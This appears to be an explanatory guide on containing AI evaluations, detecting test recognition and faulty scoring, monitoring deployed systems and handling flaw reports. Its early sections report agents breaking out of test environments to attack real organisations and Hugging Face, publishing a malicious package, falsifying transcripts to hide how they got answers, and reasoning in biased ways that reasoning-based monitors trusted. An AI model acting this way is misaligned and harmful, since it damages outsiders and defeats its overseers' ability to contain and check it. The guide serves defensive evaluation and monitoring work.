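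Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests at Irregular, a firm that builds security tests for AI developers. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, one of which had a web address that matched the name of the exercise's fictional target. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

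OpenAI had isolated its agents and tested the isolation. But all the agents could reach a shared service for installing software, and they found previously unknown flaws in it. They used the service as a message board and to get onto the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

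| Tester | Internet connection | What a connection check beforehand would have found | What would have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open on purpose | Nothing unexpected | Access only to the sites the task needed |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Open by mistake | The mistake | The check itself |
| OpenAI | Closed, but agents broke through | Probably nothing, because the flaws were unknown | Fewer shared services, and someone watching |

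The incidents do share one cause, in that many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 22 per cent of the tasks in the test (198 of 898), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Two of the incidents at Irregular also began when Claude couldn't reach its practice target. A tester can reduce this risk with little effort by checking that every task has a solution and by accepting "this can't be solved" as an answer.

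### Reviewing old tests

Anthropic discovered its incidents only because it reviewed old tests. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began checking 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all cyber tests that day and had identified the three breaches by the next day. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Testers therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a test stayed contained.

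The review also missed a fourth incident, a breach from January, because Anthropic's search had overlooked some runs. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding four known cases again is weak evidence that the scan would catch an unknown one. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a scan that finds four out of four could still miss about half of all such cases. The scan's designers also knew what those four looked like. A better check is to plant altered transcripts without telling whoever runs the scan. If the scan finds all 29 planted cases, the tester can rule out a miss rate above about 10 per cent for cases like those.

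The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale. Smaller operators can make a later search much easier by keeping good records from the start.

### Containment checks

The supplier could use this list for its own agent, and a laboratory testing a frontier model needs the same steps with stronger barriers.

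1. Have someone who didn't build the test environment try to reach outside systems from inside it, just before the run and after every change.
2. Disconnect every shared service the task doesn't need. For the rest, work out what an agent could reach if it took control of them.
3. Give fictional companies web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which nobody can register.
4. Tell the agent which systems it may touch, and that everything else is off limits.
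5. Watch the agent's actions live, and block the dangerous ones automatically.
6. Write down what will stop the test, and who can stop it.
7. Log the configuration and the version of every component.
8. Name the person who will notify anyone affected.

The case for live monitoring is strong. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, but the institute didn't notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It then ended every run in less than an hour. OpenAI had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't switched it on for the tests in which agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

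However, an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it. When Anthropic ran new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, they missed the malicious package because they treated the environment as simulated, based on Mythos 5's reasoning. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably, but testers should also have a simple rule that ignores the agent's explanations, such as an alert for any connection to an address that isn't on an approved list.

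An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided to let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a clear improvement because responders should now pause a test when they are unsure. But 30 minutes is a long time for an agent, since Claude's package reached 15 systems in about an hour. Test systems should therefore automatically block agents from publishing anything that strangers can see or download.

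The log should contain what an investigator would ask for. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know which models took part in an incident, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. The supplier should therefore record the model version, the full instructions, the tools, the filters, the time and token limits, the version of the scoring software, and the result of the connection check. It should record both the intended and the measured settings. Anthropic's instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access, so a log copied from them would have repeated the mistake.

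Agents shouldn't be able to edit the log of a test. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, trying to hide from the scoring software how they had obtained their answers. Testers can compare the transcript with a separate record of network traffic and commands, kept on a machine the agent can't reach.

Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations on the Monday. Someone with a stolen password can do a lot of damage over a weekend, so the named person needs a deputy and a list of contacts. When one company builds the test and another supplies the model, their contract should state which of them notifies the affected organisations.

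### Giving outside testers access

An outside tester can find problems that a developer has missed or would prefer not to find. Letting one in also creates risks, which the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, set out to map. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all. They describe seven risks:

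- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of how the developer built it;
- tampering with the model;
- ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- stolen login details;
- access that stays open after the work ends.

The researchers compared these risks across several kinds of access. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because a tester, or someone who stole the tester's password, could remove safeguards or plant a hidden weakness. Permission to ask questions and read the answers is among the least dangerous, but someone could still use a very large number of answers to train an imitation of the model. Stolen logins and access left open after testing ends make every other risk worse. The recommended controls are mostly ordinary security measures, such as limiting access to what the task requires, making accounts expire automatically,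 reviewing session logs and agreeing on a duty to report breaches.

The ratings rest on expert judgement, published research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The study covers only closed models, and Google supported the project. A bigger limitation is that the study deals mainly with people who abuse their access or make mistakes, and largely sets aside misbehaviour by the model itself. It appeared in May 2026, and in the incidents disclosed that summer, the models under test caused the damage and nobody stole a model. A developer that followed all of this advice would still need the containment checks.

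The Next Web treats Anthropic's four incidents as a supply-chain problem because one partner, Irregular, built all four tests. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements should help with failures like Irregular's, but they would not have helped AISI or OpenAI, which ran their own test environments.

Giving testers too little access is also a risk. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluations must be rigorous and hard to game. A tester who sees only final answers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or cheated, or whether its reasoning included a remark that the task looked like a test.

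METR had deeper access in its investigation at OpenAI, where three researchers spent six days on the premises and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. The volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers of any outside test need this kind of disclosure, because a tester who depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to be lenient.

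### Results that mislead

A test can stay perfectly contained and still give the wrong answer.

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the test in training, or found the answers during it | The score drops on new questions of equal difficulty | Keep some questions private and replace them regularly; check the log for searches |
| Weak elicitation | The score is still rising when the testers run out of time or money | Report the score as a minimum |
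| Faulty scoring | A correct answer fails, or a blank or copied one passes | Try the scorer on answers whose marks are already known |
| The model recognises the test | Its behaviour changes when the clues change | Vary the clues at random; build tests from real use |

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of 200 published questions right but only 70 per cent of 200 new ones. A gap of 20 points is too large to be chance, but the new questions might be harder. To find out, the tester can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set came out. If it scores 60 per cent on the published questions and 58 per cent on the new ones, difficulty explains only about two points of the gap. The rest is probably there because the newer model had seen the published questions.

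An agent can also find answers during the test. Some of OpenAI's agents read the public paper and code behind ExploitGym, the benchmark they were being tested on. Other agents worked out how to generate the correct answers from the code. So keeping a test out of the training data is not enough if the agent can get online and the answers are public.

ExploitGym also shows how faulty scoring can make a result too high or too low. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained each answer properly, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't included that check in its version, so according to METR the agents could have passed with the answers they already had, which would have made the score too high. METR also found that some tasks were impossible, which makes the score too low. If all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible, a perfect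 model would score only 78 per cent.

A tester can catch both faults before the first run by giving the scorer a full solution, a blank answer, and a correct answer with no work behind it. Only the full solution should pass. If nobody can write a full solution, the task may be impossible, and the tester should remove it or report it separately.

Test results also depend on the model's configuration. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A report should therefore state whether the model was tested with them.

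### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that a company's name is invented or that a task looks like a puzzle, and behave differently because of it. Assessors usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. It can also behave worse, if it treats a simulation as harmless whatever it does.

Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model treats its situation as a test, *a* the rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and *b* the rate in the others. The overall rate is

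*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Suppose *s* is 80 per cent during testing and 2 per cent in real use. A model with *a* = 1 per cent and *b* = 5 per cent will show a rate of 1.8 per cent in testing and 4.9 per cent in use. A second model with the same *b* but *a* = 40 per cent will show 33 per cent in testing and 5.7 per cent in use. Testing makes the first model look much safer than it is and the second much more dangerous, so a tester can't correct for recognition by adding a standard margin.

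It's also hard to know when a model has recognised a test. In July, Anthropic explained the incidents at Irregular largely by Claude's belief that it was in a simulation, since Claude often wrote this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the evidence without the history, were much more likely to judge them real.

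Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. AISI's experiments with the same model, described earlier, suggest the same. This means a tester can't find *a* and *b* by sorting runs according to what the model wrote about its situation, because a model biased towards finishing its task may both write "this is a simulation" and attack. Changing the clues at random and comparing the results, as Anthropic did, is more reliable. This method also showed that Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when the clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack.

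Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a simulation to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the simulated version of the package incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

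These figures measure harmful actions rather than how often a model can tell a test from real use. A tester can measure that directly by mixing transcripts from both, asking the model how likely each is to be a test, and calculating the AUROC. A high AUROC shows only that the model can tell them apart when asked, and it may not do so unprompted.

Tests built from real traffic contain fewer clues. In the OpenAI study that replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, real users had written the messages, so nobody had to invent a scenario. This is harder with an agent. The supplier can replay last month's conversations with the stock figures recorded at the time, but if the new agent searches for a product that the old one didn't, there is no recorded reply. Software has to make one up, which can bring the clues back. The supplier should mark where this happens in each conversation and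 report results from before and after that point separately.

Replayed conversations also contain customers' names and delivery addresses, which the supplier has to replace with plausible ones before the test. The supplier still needs invented cases of attempted theft and poisoning, because a month of ordinary orders may not include any.

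## Monitoring a system in use

Once the supplier opens its agent to customers, the agent will receive requests that the tests didn't include. Monitoring means recording what a system does in use and checking whether it still behaves as its operator expected from the tests.

### What to watch

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories. The supplier might use them like this.

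| Category | Question | What the supplier could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of orders that match what the customer asked for |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Reply times and failed stock checks |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to the people who use it, and are its results good? | How often customers correct or cancel an order |
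| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Refused requests for restricted chemicals, by account |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Whether each restricted item has its own approval on record |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether customers who write in German get more refusals than those who write in English |

The categories overlap, since a customer might receive the wrong acid because of a fault in the agent or a confusing question on the screen. They are most useful for finding gaps in a monitoring plan. An operator with a good IT department may keep detailed records of reply times but not know how often customers correct the agent's orders.

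Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by category. The team also reviewed 87 papers, but the literature review stopped in June 2025. The report therefore describes what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't test any monitoring method.

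The participants' most general complaint was a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. They also described poor sharing of incident information, logs scattered across separate computer systems, and a shortage of correct answers to compare a system's output with. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues suggest could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. One participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so the supplier may learn more by counting corrected orders.

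### Changes in inputs, right answers and the model

A monitoring plan has to cover three kinds of change, because a check that detects one can easily miss another.

| What changes | Example at the hospital | How to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating younger patients | Compare recent images and patients with earlier ones |
| The relation between an input and the right answer | A new infection causes the shadow on an X-ray that used to mean ordinary pneumonia | Compare the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses |
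| The model or the software around it | The vendor retrains the model or changes the score at which it raises an alert | Run the same test images regularly and compare the outputs |

*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between an input and its right answer. It is the hardest kind of change to notice, because the images can look exactly as they did before. Several kinds of change can also happen together. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic, which changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines may change its symptoms.

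Changes by a vendor are the easiest to detect if the operator prepares for them. The hospital can keep 200 images that it never gives to the vendor and run them every night. Since the images stay the same, different answers mean that something in the system has changed. A language model's answers vary even when the system hasn't changed, so the supplier would have to run each test question several times and compare the rates of correct answers.

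*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the model version for each clinical release and recording the data and software behind it. It also recommends reassessing performance after even small changes, such as a new threshold or a different way of feeding in the data. A deployer that uses a model over the internet may be unable to lock the version, which makes the nightly test more important.

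### A test for changed inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers, such as patients' ages or the brightness of images. The hospital could use it on ages as follows:

1. Take the ages of 1,000 patients from the period when the hospital tested the model.
2. Take the ages of 1,000 patients from this month.
3. For every age, calculate the share of each group that is that age or younger.
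4. Find the largest gap between the two shares.
5. Compare the gap with 1.36 × √[(*n* + *m*)/(*n* × *m*)], where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the groups.

If nothing has changed, the gap will exceed this limit only about 5 per cent of the time. For two groups of 1,000, the limit is 6.1 percentage points. Suppose 30 per cent of the earlier patients were 40 or younger, compared with 42 per cent this month. The gap is at least 12 points, so the hospital can be fairly sure that its mix of patients has changed.

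This doesn't mean the model has become less accurate. With 100,000 patients in each group, the limit falls to 0.6 points, and the test will detect differences too small to matter. The size of a change also doesn't reliably show how much it will harm accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on damaged ones. Moving the digit looked like the least serious damage to a person, but it reduced accuracy the most. The network lost little accuracy on some images with obvious damage. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check the model's answers, and a hospital that retrains after every alarm will waste a lot of work.

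### Why daily checks produce false alarms

Suppose radiologists check a new random sample of the model's answers each day, and the hospital tests whether the error rate has risen above 10 per cent, using the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the true rate is exactly 10 per cent, each day's test has about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 51 per cent after two weeks (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>), 79 per cent after 30 days and close to 100 per cent after a year.

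Pooling all the answers since launch makes false alarms build up more slowly, because Tuesday's data then includes Monday's, but each new check is still another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard statistical bound that should be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10 per cent when they checked once, but quickly exceeded that when they rechecked as data arrived.

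The hospital could divide its 5 per cent allowance for false alarms among the year's 365 checks, leaving about 0.014 per cent for each. This keeps false alarms within that limit, but it ignores the overlap between checks, so the hospital will take longer than necessary to notice a real problem.

### An alarm that allows constant checking

An *anytime-valid* monitor keeps the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long it runs. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses this definition and looks for monitors that also react quickly to real changes. One way to build such a monitor is to keep the score of an imaginary gambler, like the one who bet on new kinds of failure in the discussion of sample sizes. Here the gambler bets that the model makes too many errors:

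1. Choose the highest tolerable error rate, in this case 10 per cent.
2. Start with a score of 1.
3. Whenever a radiologist checks an answer, double the score if the model was wrong. If it was right, reduce the score by one ninth.
4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

At an error rate of exactly 10 per cent, each answer multiplies the score by an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The gambler therefore has no advantage, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. This is true whether the hospital looks at the score once a year or after every answer. If the error rate rises to 20 per cent, the gambler has an advantage, and the score will reach 20 after an average of roughly 75 checked answers.

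Good performance makes the score very small, so a later decline takes longer to detect. After 95 right answers and five wrong ones, the score is about 0.0004. If the error rate then rises to 20 per cent, the hospital will need about 250 more checked answers to raise the alarm. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe repeatedly starting new tests and raising the alarm when any one of them reaches the limit. The hospital could start a new score every week. False alarms will eventually occur, but on average the first will come no sooner than 20 weeks after launch. Raising the limit from 20 to 100 extends this to nearly two years but slows detection.

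Their own procedure compares the error rate in use with the rate before release. They calculate the highest plausible error rate from the original test, add a tolerance, and raise the alarm when the *lowest* plausible rate in use exceeds the total. For example, if the model made errors on 8 per cent of test images, with a margin of uncertainty of 2.5 points, and the hospital tolerates a rise of 5 points, the lowest plausible rate in use must exceed 15.5 per cent to raise the alarm. This keeps the hospital from blaming the model for a difference that could come from a small original test.

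*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a betting test for each setting an operator might choose, such as the score at which a model raises an alert, to identify settings that have become unreliable. An operator could then move to another setting instead of switching the system off.

### When outcomes arrive late

All of these alarms depend on knowing the right answers, which may take months to arrive. A missed fracture might be discovered within a week, but a missed tumour only after a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts answers that arrive late in batches, but it can't detect a problem until they arrive.

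The hospital should group results by the date of the X-ray and state how many final diagnoses it has for each month. Patients whose condition worsens tend to come back soon, so an error rate based on the first results from March may make the model look worse than it was.

For systems that clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests asking a radiologist to read a random sample, which can give some early answers about whether the system was right. The paper warns against relying on reports of harm, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

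A second model can reduce the amount of checking the radiologist has to do. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes an anytime-valid method that combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones. Suppose a second model grades 10,000 answers and marks 6 per cent as wrong. Radiologists check 200 of those answers, chosen at random, and find that the second model underestimated the error rate by 3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 9 per cent. It is still uncertain because the correction is based on only 200 checks, but it is usually more precise than an estimate from those checks alone if the second model is reasonably good.

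To help decide how much to check, the hospital can use signals that take no extra work to collect, such as doctors overriding the model more often or a change in the inputs. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) mentions a method that uses evidence of drift to set the size of each audit. The hospital might check 50 images in an ordinary week and 300 in the week after a new scanner arrives.

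### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model before there was much independent evidence that it worked.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports from Epic's own documents and earlier studies. The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of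 all stays, and about one alert in eight was correct.

Some of the disagreement came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that relied on billing codes and wasn't useful to doctors. Accuracy also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital couldn't have known where in that range the model would fall without testing it on its own patients.

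Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at all four. But according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

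The new version still needs local monitoring. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Even at the right threshold, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases.

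### Alerts that change the outcome

When staff act on alerts, they change the data that the hospital uses to judge the model. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small.

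If an alert leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the hospital may record a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments *confounding medical interventions* and use causal inference methods to deal with them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model's measured accuracy can fall after release because the model is helping patients. Accuracy can also stay high while the model harms them. For example, if doctors stop treating patients who are predicted to die, more of those patients will die and the predictions will look accurate.

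A hospital should therefore track patient outcomes, including deaths and time to treatment, as well as the model's accuracy. Outcomes are harder to track because many other things affect whether patients survive. The 2026 sepsis study didn't measure whether the new version saved lives.

### Failures that accuracy doesn't reveal

Some of the most useful monitoring is very simple. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms it built itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, among others, and gets an alert whenever a new scanner model appears in the data. But it found two of its clearest problems by counting how often each algorithm ran.

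In both cases the weekly count had dropped to zero. One algorithm, which maps nerve fibres in brain scans, stopped receiving scans because the description attached to them had changed and the routing software no longer recognised them. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Changes to the computer systems had cut it off, and the clinic retired it because an alternative was already in use. An accuracy check would have found neither problem, because the algorithms received no images and so made no errors.

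Unexpectedly high counts can also be a sign of a problem. When approvals of one algorithm's results suddenly rose, Cook and colleagues traced the rise to a new user who had been handling those results by mistake while looking for results from another algorithm. Because approved results can go into a patient's record, the team corrected the user and changed its training materials.

This report is by the people who built the algorithms, at a large hospital group with its own engineers. Elsewhere, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology often consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. A smaller hospital could still start with a weekly count.

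Monitoring results are sometimes fairly reassuring. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed a model that predicts deaths after surgery and found a statistically significant but modest fall in AUROC. The original data included outpatients while the follow-up covered inpatients, so the change in patients may explain at least some of the fall.

### Finding rare misuse

An operator looking for misuse has a different statistical problem, because almost every conversation is innocent. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month, ten of which are real attempts to cause serious harm, and a detector catches 99 per cent of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about ten real attempts and 1,000 innocent conversations, so about 99 in every 100 flags are false. If the operator closed flagged accounts automatically, about 100 innocent users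 would lose their accounts for every attacker who did.

Several layers of review make this manageable:

1. The detector checks all million conversations and flags about 1,010.
2. A slower and more expensive model reads each flagged conversation in full, along with the account's recent history. Suppose it keeps 95 per cent of the real attempts and 5 per cent of the false flags. That leaves nine real attempts and 50 innocent conversations.
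3. Trained staff read the remaining 59 and decide what to do.

At ten minutes per conversation, staff need about 10 hours instead of 168, but the system now catches 94 per cent of real attempts instead of 99. The second layer also has to use information that the first didn't have. Both models may flag a toxicology lecturer's questions if they use only the wording, but the account history could show a term's worth of lecture notes.

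The response can become more severe at each layer. After the first flag, the provider might delay a reply or withhold one dangerous detail, which does little harm if the flag is wrong. The provider should not close an account until a person has reviewed the case.

A much larger share of the same detector's flags are correct where real attempts are more common. If ten out of 1,000 conversations in a group are real attempts, it will catch about ten and wrongly flag only one. The laboratory supplier could therefore concentrate its monitoring on customers whose order for a restricted chemical has just been refused. It would still need a lighter check on everyone else, since it would otherwise miss an attacker with a clean record. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, cite a more formal approach by Hua and colleagues, who combine several monitors to catch as many bad outputs as possible within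 a fixed budget.

The 99 per cent is the least certain number in this example. It comes from attempts that the provider already knew about, and attackers change their methods. Random checks of unflagged conversations won't reveal much, because even if the detector missed half the real attempts, there would be only five among nearly a million conversations. The provider can instead plant realistic attempts, as in the check on searches of old test transcripts, and count how many the detector misses. Someone who splits a plan into harmless questions across several chatbots may go undetected by all of them.

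### What misuse reports can show

Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have caught. These reports can show that a kind of misuse happens and how people carried it out, which helps other operators write threat profiles and test their own detectors.

A developer's report of the misuse it has caught can't establish how common misuse is, since it leaves out everyone the developer didn't catch. If a developer closes 100 accounts for fraud one quarter and 200 the next, fraud may have doubled, or the developer may have doubled its number of users or improved its detector. A report with no cases of biological misuse could mean that nobody tried it or that the developer failed to detect it. The developer also chooses which cases to describe, and outsiders usually can't check them.

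The reports would be much more informative if they also said how many conversations the developer scanned, what share of flags its staff upheld, and how many planted attempts it caught. Outsiders rarely have even basic facts about enforcement. Rao and colleagues cite work by Klyman, who found little information on how developers respond to violations of their rules or whether users can appeal.

### Privacy

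An operator looking for misuse has to examine users' conversations, which can include details of their illnesses, debts and marriages. In the example above, the detector flags 1,000 innocent conversations along with ten real attempts at misuse. Critics can fairly object that monitoring intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong, and that people may not ask about suicide or abortion if they expect a stranger to read the question.

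Removing names only partly protects users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research by Chan and colleagues showing that timestamps and details of someone's activities could be enough to identify them. Software that removes personal information also misses a lot of sensitive material, such as sexual stories that users write with a chatbot.

Operators can study patterns of use without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, summarises how large numbers of people use Claude. This works well for noticing when customers start using a system for something new, but a summary of a million conversations won't identify the one person planning a poisoning. Tamkin and colleagues, who describe Clio, call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity, and add that the tool can't determine for certain what a user intends.

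Another response is to keep monitoring within the organisation that already holds the conversations. This prevents leaks to outside reviewers but does little to reassure users who distrust that organisation. It can also keep other operators from learning what the monitoring finds, because a provider's privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing the findings.

Layered review better answers part of the objection, since staff read 59 conversations instead of 1,010. The operator can limit the intrusion further by searching only for a short list of severe harms, deleting false flags quickly and recording which employee opened each conversation. Software still scans everyone's conversations, so part of the objection remains. The case for scanning is strong when it could catch an attempt at mass murder, and much weaker when the operator is looking for rude language.

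Operators can sometimes avoid the conflict. For example, the supplier can find most suspicious purchases in the order records it already has to keep, without reading what customers say to the agent.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can monitor an open-weight model that someone runs privately, because the developer never receives the conversations. A participant in NIST's workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". This privacy benefits a person who wants to discuss an illness in confidence, but also someone planning a poisoning.

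Companies that offer an open-weight model as an online service can still watch for misuse, and the model's developer can learn something from them. But these companies' customers may behave quite differently from people who chose to run the model on their own computers.

When someone uses a model privately, others can notice misuse only outside the AI system. Someone who plans a poisoning with a private model still has to obtain the chemicals, and the supplier can check the order without knowing whether a model helped plan it.

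## Handling reports of flaws and incidents

Customers, outside researchers and the owners of websites that agents visit can notice failures that an operator's monitoring misses, so the operator needs a way to receive their reports and act on them. The operator also has to report problems itself, since its system may have harmed someone who doesn't know yet.

### The path of a report

Suppose a university chemist finds that the laboratory supplier's agent will still suggest substitutes for a restricted chemical if the customer claims to be checking an old inventory. She writes to the supplier, which takes these steps:

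1. Someone acknowledges the report within a day and asks for the full conversation, the date, and how many attempts failed as well as how many worked.
2. A tester repeats the conversation in a copy of the system, with the same model version and settings, and counts how often the agent suggests a substitute.
3. The team rates the severity, based on the possible harm, who could cause it and how easily.
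4. The team limits the harm straight away by sending every question about restricted chemicals to a member of staff, then works on a repair.
5. The tester tries the chemist's wording again, along with new wordings and ordinary questions that the agent should still answer.
6. The supplier tells the model's provider and any other company likely to have the same flaw.
7. The supplier tells the chemist what it did and publishes a summary.

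If the flaw may already have harmed someone outside the company, that person needs to hear about it before the tester finishes step 2, because they may be able to protect themselves.

### Why AI flaws fit software practice badly

Security engineers developed this process for ordinary software, where the same input usually triggers the same bug. A language model's answers vary, so if a flaw appears in 5 per cent of runs, a tester who tries ten times has a 60 per cent chance of missing it. The tester needs about 60 tries, by the rule of three, to be fairly sure of seeing it. The supplier therefore shouldn't close a report as "could not reproduce" after a few attempts.

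Halving how often a flaw occurs would halve the number of customers who run into it by accident, but an attacker can keep trying. The team should therefore rate accidents by harm and frequency, and misuse by harm and the total effort an attacker needs.

Repairs are also less certain than in ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a bug by correcting the faulty code, but nobody can find the faulty line in a language model. Developers instead train the model on examples of the attack, change its instructions or add a filter, and a close variant of the attack may still work. Suppose the agent suggested a substitute in 14 of 20 runs before the repair, and afterwards in none of 60 runs with the chemist's wording but in 6 of 60 with new wordings. The supplier has reduced the flaw but not fixed it, and should keep the report open. Someone who hasn't seen the repair should write the new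 wordings, because the engineers who made it may write ones that match the examples they had in mind.

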